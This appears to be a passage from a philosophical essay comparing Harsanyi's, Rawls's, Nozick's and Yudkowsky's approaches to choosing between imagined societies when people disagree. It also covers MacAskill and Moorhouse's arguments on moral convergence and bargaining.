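If her hosts choose the five, the chance is probably higher. She also won't see what people lost when W replaced A. The founders may have closed the carpenters' workshops and cleared villages whose language nobody speaks any more, and many of those who objected may be dead. She could learn about them only from archives and emigrants. Someone who would keep W if it already existed can therefore consistently oppose creating it.

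### Judging from every position

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi described a judge who has to consider everyone. She imagines that she has an equal chance of being each person in the society, with that person's circumstances and also that person's tastes. She doesn't ask how she would like cleaning sewers. She asks how good it is to be this particular conscript, who may hate the smell but enjoy the company. Preferences of this kind, such as preferring to be the carpenter in A with his tastes to being the conscript in W with hers, are called extended preferences. If the judge follows the usual rules for choosing under risk, she values a world of n people at:

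V(world) = [U(being person 1) + … + U(being person n)] ÷ n

She therefore prefers the world with the higher average.

Rawls uses a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice*. People choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, their talents or what they will value in life. Unlike Harsanyi's judge, they don't know how likely they are to end up in any position. Rawls argues that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then allow only inequalities that benefit the worst-off group.

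These devices can favour different worlds. The scores below are invented.

| World | Positions | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of people at 70, 40% at 45 | 60 | 45 |
| W | 90% at 80, 10% at 20 (the conscripts) | 74 | 20 |

Harsanyi's judge prefers W, and would do so unless the conscripts' lives fell below −120. A judge who looks only at the worst position prefers A, even if W conscripts only one person in a million. In Omelas, if 9,999 citizens live at 95 and the child at −100, the average is still high, at 94.98.

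Harsanyi thought it absurd to consider only the worst case. Someone with a dull job in New York who followed that rule would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls could answer that people choose the principles of their society once, for their descendants as well as themselves, and without the statistics that airline passengers have. The table leaves out much of Rawls's theory. He compares positions by goods such as income and opportunity rather than by how well lives go overall. His guarantee of basic liberties would probably rule out lifelong conscription before anyone compared scores.

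Different judges using Harsanyi's device may also assign different values to U. Harsanyi believed they would assign the same values, because the same general laws explain how anyone's circumstances produce their preferences. The philosopher John Broome objected that the causes of a preference are not what the preference is about. Two judges could agree completely on why the conscript and the carpenter want what they want, and still disagree about whose life is better to have, perhaps because one judge grew up in A and the other in W.

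A judge who takes on everyone's tastes also takes on the tastes that a society has manufactured. The lower castes in Huxley's Brave New World like their work, so a judge who might be any of them, with their tastes, would rate their lives highly. According to a definition that crazy88 and a co-author quote, Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. But as Brandt's critics noticed, early conditioning may persist no matter how much information a person has.

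### An agreement nobody made

An advocate of W might tell a conscript that she would have agreed to the draft if she hadn't known who would be drafted. Ronald Dworkin argued in a 1973 essay on Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if someone asked. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

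The conscript can similarly reply that she never agreed to anything. Chwang's defence of subsequent consent at least required her to consent at some point, or to be disposed to, but a veil of ignorance requires neither.

Imagining an agreement can still help people find reasons, and Dworkin thought this was its proper use. If people would accept a rule only because they knew it would favour them, that is a reason to think it unfair. Rawls likewise treated the imagined agreement as a way of bringing together conditions we already think fair. The advocate should then give the conscript those reasons directly, such as that somebody must clean the sewers and that a lottery gave everyone the same chance of being drafted.

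She can answer that W could share the work instead. If everyone spent a tenth of life as a conscript, and the scores simply added up over time, every resident would have:

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

The average would stay the same and the worst position would rise from 20 to 74, so both kinds of judge would prefer this version of W to A. The conscript has found a better proposal by disputing the reasons, which she couldn't have done if her imaginary consent had settled the matter.

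### Unanimity, majority and leaving

Real people will still disagree about W after careful thought. One way to respect all of them is to require unanimity, but large groups almost never reach it. If each person independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of endorsing W, a village of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of unanimity, and a town of 10,000 has about one chance in 22,000. Requiring unanimity also protects whatever already exists. Under that rule, a single slaveholder could have blocked abolition, and once W was in place, a single enthusiast could prevent a return to A.

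A majority vote avoids the deadlock but ignores how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of people would gain 1 point each if W made group child-rearing compulsory, and the other 40 per cent would lose 5. The measure would pass although it made the average person worse off:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

Voting to allow group child-rearing, rather than to require it, would let most of the 60 per cent have what they want with little harm to the rest. Nozick applied this idea to whole societies in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He proposed a framework of many voluntary communities, each with its own rules. People could found a community, join any that would accept them, and leave. A community could abolish wages or private property if its members had joined voluntarily.

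Nozick's two main reasons for this were that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them, and that nobody knows enough to design the best society in advance. Even if there were one ideal pattern, he thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could plan it (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). He preferred what he called filter devices, in which people try many arrangements, abandon the bad ones and improve the rest.

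The framework turns a choice between A and W into many smaller choices. The carpenter can keep his workshop, and the couple who loved the pilot town can move to a permanent one. Karnofsky imagines a waiting room where people can choose between worlds and add new ones. He thinks there may be no single world everyone could accept as a utopia, since some people want to abolish economic inequality and others want to preserve it, and he isn't certain that even a choice of worlds would work for everyone. A person who thinks inequality is unjust wherever it occurs won't be satisfied with an equal town of her own. A right to leave lets her find a life she can endorse, but, as with those who walked away from Omelas, leaving does little to change her judgement of the whole.

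The framework isn't neutral either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that any society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", meaning rights against interference. A voter who believes that rich communities owe help to children in poor ones would reject this limit. So people who disagree about A and W may also disagree about the framework meant to let them live with that disagreement.

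### Children, exits and rivers

Children don't choose the community they are born into, and their parents may teach them that no other life is decent. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that Nozick recognised this. He says someone must make sure children learn what alternatives exist, but doesn't say how. The essay considers a law requiring every community to give its children a basic education. Some communities survive only because their children never hear about other ways of living, so even this seemingly modest law would end their ways of life. Learning about alternatives also doesn't give children access to them. A twelve-year-old in the example society can read about families with two parents but can't join one.

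Adults can leave, but they lose something by moving. Suppose a woman rates her life in W at 50 and expects 65 elsewhere. If moving would mean losing friendships and property worth 20 points to her, she will stay. Her neighbours may take this as approval of W, though she thinks another community is better by 15 points. The right to leave also doesn't entitle her to join another community, and every community she likes may turn her away because it prefers younger members.

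Nozick's framework needs someone to protect people's right to leave their communities. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks Nozick's minimal state is badly suited to this. The state would have to raise taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus, such as one whose members had chosen to work very little. It would also have to decide what the right to leave requires. If members can take their share of the common property, communities that own everything together become harder to maintain, but if they must leave with nothing, few can afford to go. Kukathas concludes that anarchy would serve the framework better. But under anarchy, it is hard to see who would help a member whose community refused to let her leave.

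Communities also share rivers, air and diseases. If a town's residents start living to 200 instead of 80 and the number of births each year stays the same, its population will eventually be two and a half times as large. Its neighbours may then have less water for their farms. They don't want to live in that town and have never objected to its customs, but they need a say in how much water it takes from the river, and they can't get one by leaving their own town. Some common authority would have to divide the water, and it would face the same choice between unanimity and majority rule.

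### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a different way to deal with disagreement. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B. Extrapolating a volition is easy here, and Yudkowsky names three ways in which it gets harder. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the carpenter's informed verdict depends on the order in which he learns things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in a person who would want to live in X if he lived in Y, and in Y if he lived in X. "Distance" is how hard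 it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky treats agreement as a matter of degree, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. He also wants the AI to give more weight to a "no" than to a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

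These rules would make it hard to impose W on people who strongly object to it, which seems right for group child-rearing. They are less attractive where doing nothing also does harm. If a minority's clear objection blocked a treatment for ageing, people who wanted to live to 200 would die at 80. In the same paper, Yudkowsky demotes the rules to possible features of a later arrangement, because a need for compromise could trap people in the programmers' first attempt. He intended the extrapolation only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose some other procedure or none.

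Part of Yudkowsky's argument resembles the veil of ignorance. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of ruining the future and ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same kind of machine. They can't usefully tell the atheist to follow the Qur'an, since he wouldn't. The best advice they could expect him to take is to consult everyone's extrapolated wishes, and Yudkowsky thinks they should follow it themselves. People who each want their own values to win may therefore agree on a procedure that favours none of them. A believer who is sure of his revelation could still refuse, because he wouldn't consider it cautious to give mistaken views a vote.

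Yudkowsky admits that the procedure could go badly. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might disenfranchise the rest or permit the torture of newly created minds. He rejects a bill of rights because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He suggests instead a Last Judge, who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off, but not change the result. This is a reasonable safeguard against disaster, but it depends heavily on a verdict given in advance. The judge also couldn't treat shock as a sign of a bad outcome, since Yudkowsky expects even a good future to be shocking.

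A variant by Nick Tarleton, which crazy88 and a co-author describe, would extrapolate each person separately and then combine the results through negotiation. Yudkowsky prefers to include people's influence on each other, because they don't form their values in isolation. But people can also pressure each other into agreeing, so it matters whether they would agree for good reasons or just to get along.

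### Would reflection bring people together?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this in two essays from MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025). *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, which even a rich and peaceful society could miss through a single serious moral error. The companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), asks whether people would converge on the target anyway. That would require most people with power to reach the correct view of what makes a future good and be motivated to act on it.

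There are grounds for optimism. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Very capable AI advisors could correct factual errors and reason about ethics better than any human.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this shows less than it seems to. Health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences will both fund hospitals. Once everyone is healthy, the first may want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, which the second may think worthless. People also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon church, under heavy pressure from the American government, gave up polygamy in 1890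 after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Today's agreement may also be close only because nobody has reflected very much. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a partly random walk. If two people start at the same spot and each takes n steps of one metre in random directions, the typical distance between them is:

√(2n) metres

After 10 steps they are about 4.5 metres apart, and after 1,000 about 45. They would stay together only if something drew them both towards the same place.

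Past moral change does not establish that such a force exists. Many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights, but we judge that change by the values it gave us, so our approval has the same weakness as a residents' verdict. The trend may also have depended on who won certain wars, or on industrial economies that rewarded liberal values. And some past progress came from groups who demanded better treatment, which the chickens that humans kill, about 200 million a day, cannot do.

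Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral realism makes people more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but less likely to be motivated by them. If the truth about value doesn't depend on what humans want, it may be alien to them, and they may refuse to learn it or learn it and not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person choosing a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would no longer favour her partner over strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

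If there is no independent truth, a person's idealised values stay closer to what she already cares about, but then there is no obvious reason for different people's values to converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting only to maximise pleasure, would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were best, and shared human nature seems too weak to ensure that they would.

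This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but a weaker one against expecting them to agree on which of two given worlds is better. People with quite different ideals can all prefer W to A if W has less disease and no one is poor. How far they agree depends on what W changes. Longer healthy lives serve many ideals, whereas group child-rearing serves some and conflicts with others. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), one participant contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different, and expects both groups to help prevent catastrophe and then disagree profoundly about what should come next.

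### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, they can agree that he will recycle and she will stop littering. Both will then think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people who want a familiar kind of utopia could take our galaxy and leave other galaxies to a minority who want to create as much well-being as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill says considerations like these have raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

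Bargaining can also make things worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care hand over some of their resources. If the threat works, the animal lovers lose resources and gain nothing, and if it fails, the animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if only a small share of threats were carried out, they could destroy much of the future's value, particularly on views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness. The result of bargaining also depends on who has power at the start and what happens if nobody agrees. For example, the conscripts in W would get little from a bargain if failing to agree meant they had to go on cleaning the sewers.

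Trade works best when people care about different things. An advocate who mainly wants 200-year lives and a carpenter who mainly wants to keep his workshop could settle on a society with both. Trade works less well when people care about the same thing in incompatible ways, like two believers who each want the only temple to be for their own god. Supporters and opponents of group child-rearing have the same problem if each side cares how all children grow up, not only its own.
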